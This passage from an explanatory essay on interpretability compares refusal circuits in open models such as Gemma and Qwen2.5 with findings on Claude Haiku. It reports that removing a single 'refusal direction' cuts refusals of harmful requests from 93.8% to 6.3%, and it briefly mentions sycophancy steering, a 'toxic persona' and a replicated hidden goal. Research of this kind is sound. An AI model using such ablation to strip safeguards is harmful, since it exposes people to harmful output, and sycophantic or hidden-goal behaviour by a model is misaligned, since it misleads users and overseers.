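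The release is more limited for tracing whole circuits. It includes CLTs only for the two smallest models, with at most about half a million features, compared with 30 million in Haiku's. Its crosscoders combine several layers of one model, so they don't compare the base model with the chat version. The paper's one comparison of attribution graphs uses the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, but the prompt, an unfinished acronym for the "National Data Authority", is again plain text that a base model could complete. McDougall and colleagues list jailbreaks, hallucinations and the effects of fine-tuning as open problems that others might study with the tools.

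An outsider can still use these tools to trace the question about Michael Batkin in both versions of Gemma 3 1B, using the format that suits each. If the chat version apologised, the graphs would show whether the features behind the apology also exist in the base model and whether dialogue labels activate them there. However, both versions might invent a sport because the model is so small.

### Refusal circuits in open chat models

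Two studies of open chat models have tested parts of Haiku's refusal mechanism with other methods. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tracked seven transcoder features linked to refusal, one in each layer from 18 to 24, while a chat model continued a harmful text. The features were barely active. When the researchers inserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn into the middle of the text, the features became active on those tokens, and the model stopped complying and refused.

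In Haiku, features for the dialogue labels also contribute to refusals, and if the model didn't refuse at the start of a reply, it couldn't do so until it began a new sentence. The open model shows a similar dependence on position. It had the features needed to refuse, but they stayed inactive until a new turn began. The feature measurements come from a single prompt. The experiment changes only the format and uses the chat model's weights throughout, so it can't show whether a base model would react to the same tokens.

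Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, examined how the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B produces its refusal signal. They used the method of Arditi and colleagues to find a refusal direction at layer 15, then searched separately for the connections that build up the signal before that layer and those that carry it to the output afterwards. These connections run between attention layers and MLPs, not between features with readable labels.

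A good circuit should be enough to produce the effect and also necessary for it. Let $s_1$ be the score of interest, such as the strength of the refusal signal, in a normal run, and $s_0$ the score in a corrupted run, in which the researchers have removed the refusal direction. For a chosen set of connections, let $s_{\text{keep}}$ be the score when only those connections keep their normal values, and $s_{\text{cut}}$ the score when only they take their corrupted values. The researchers then compute

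$$F = \frac{s_{\text{keep}} - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}, \qquad N = \frac{s_1 - s_{\text{cut}}}{s_1 - s_0}$$

$F$ is close to 100 percent if the circuit restores the score while everything else stays corrupted, and $N$ is close to 100 percent if corrupting only the circuit destroys the score. On 64 held-out harmful prompts, a circuit of 699 connections out of about 261,000 had an $F$ of 98.8 percent and an $N$ of 93.9 percent. The researchers then let the model write full replies with a larger set of 3,000 connections.

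| Condition | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Normal model | 93.8% |
| Refusal direction removed | 6.3% |
| Direction removed, but the 3,000 connections left intact | 95.3% |
| Only the 3,000 connections corrupted | 20.3% |

Corrupting random sets of connections of the same size barely changed the refusal score at the end of the prompt. After corrupting the chosen set, the researchers restored only the amount of activity along the refusal direction at layer 15, a single number at each token of the prompt. This recovered 94 percent of the lost score. So in Qwen, most of what this circuit contributes to the start of a refusal passes through that one direction. The researchers caution that this doesn't mean all natural refusals are one-dimensional.

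When they steered the model along a direction for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, its average sycophancy score fell from 80.2 to 38.7. A compact set of 2,998 connections accounted for almost all of the effect. But when the model became less sycophantic because its instructions had changed, activity along that direction explained less than a third of the difference. So a direction can control a behaviour without being the main way the model normally produces it. The same could be true of the feature groups in Haiku, especially where the researchers had to push them to many times their normal strength.

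Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied only the chat model, so they couldn't tell which parts of their circuits came from post-training. The weights of both the chat model and Qwen2.5's base version are public, so anyone can repeat the tests and search the base model for the same 699 connections. That search would show whether the connections predate chat training.

### Did the model have to be a closed one?

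Researchers have continued to report findings from closed models since Haiku, but outsiders can't check them without the weights. OpenAI's 2025 study of the "toxic persona" feature compared GPT-4o's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data. The comparison shows what a narrow extra stage of training did to the model, but not how OpenAI turned the base model into an assistant. The coin-flip experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the base model, but it measured the models' predictions without tracing their causes.

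Researchers could have done much of the work on refusal with an open chat model, as the studies of Gemma, Llama and Qwen show. Open models also let researchers compare checkpoints. The hidden goal was also replicated in Llama.

Models differ, however, in whether they decline to answer by default. Haiku seems to decline unless it recognizes a name, while Qwen3-1.7B usually attempts an answer. A correct description of Qwen's mechanism could therefore be wrong about Claude. Studies of open models can show which mechanisms are common, but someone with access to a particular product's weights has to examine them to learn what determines whether it answers.
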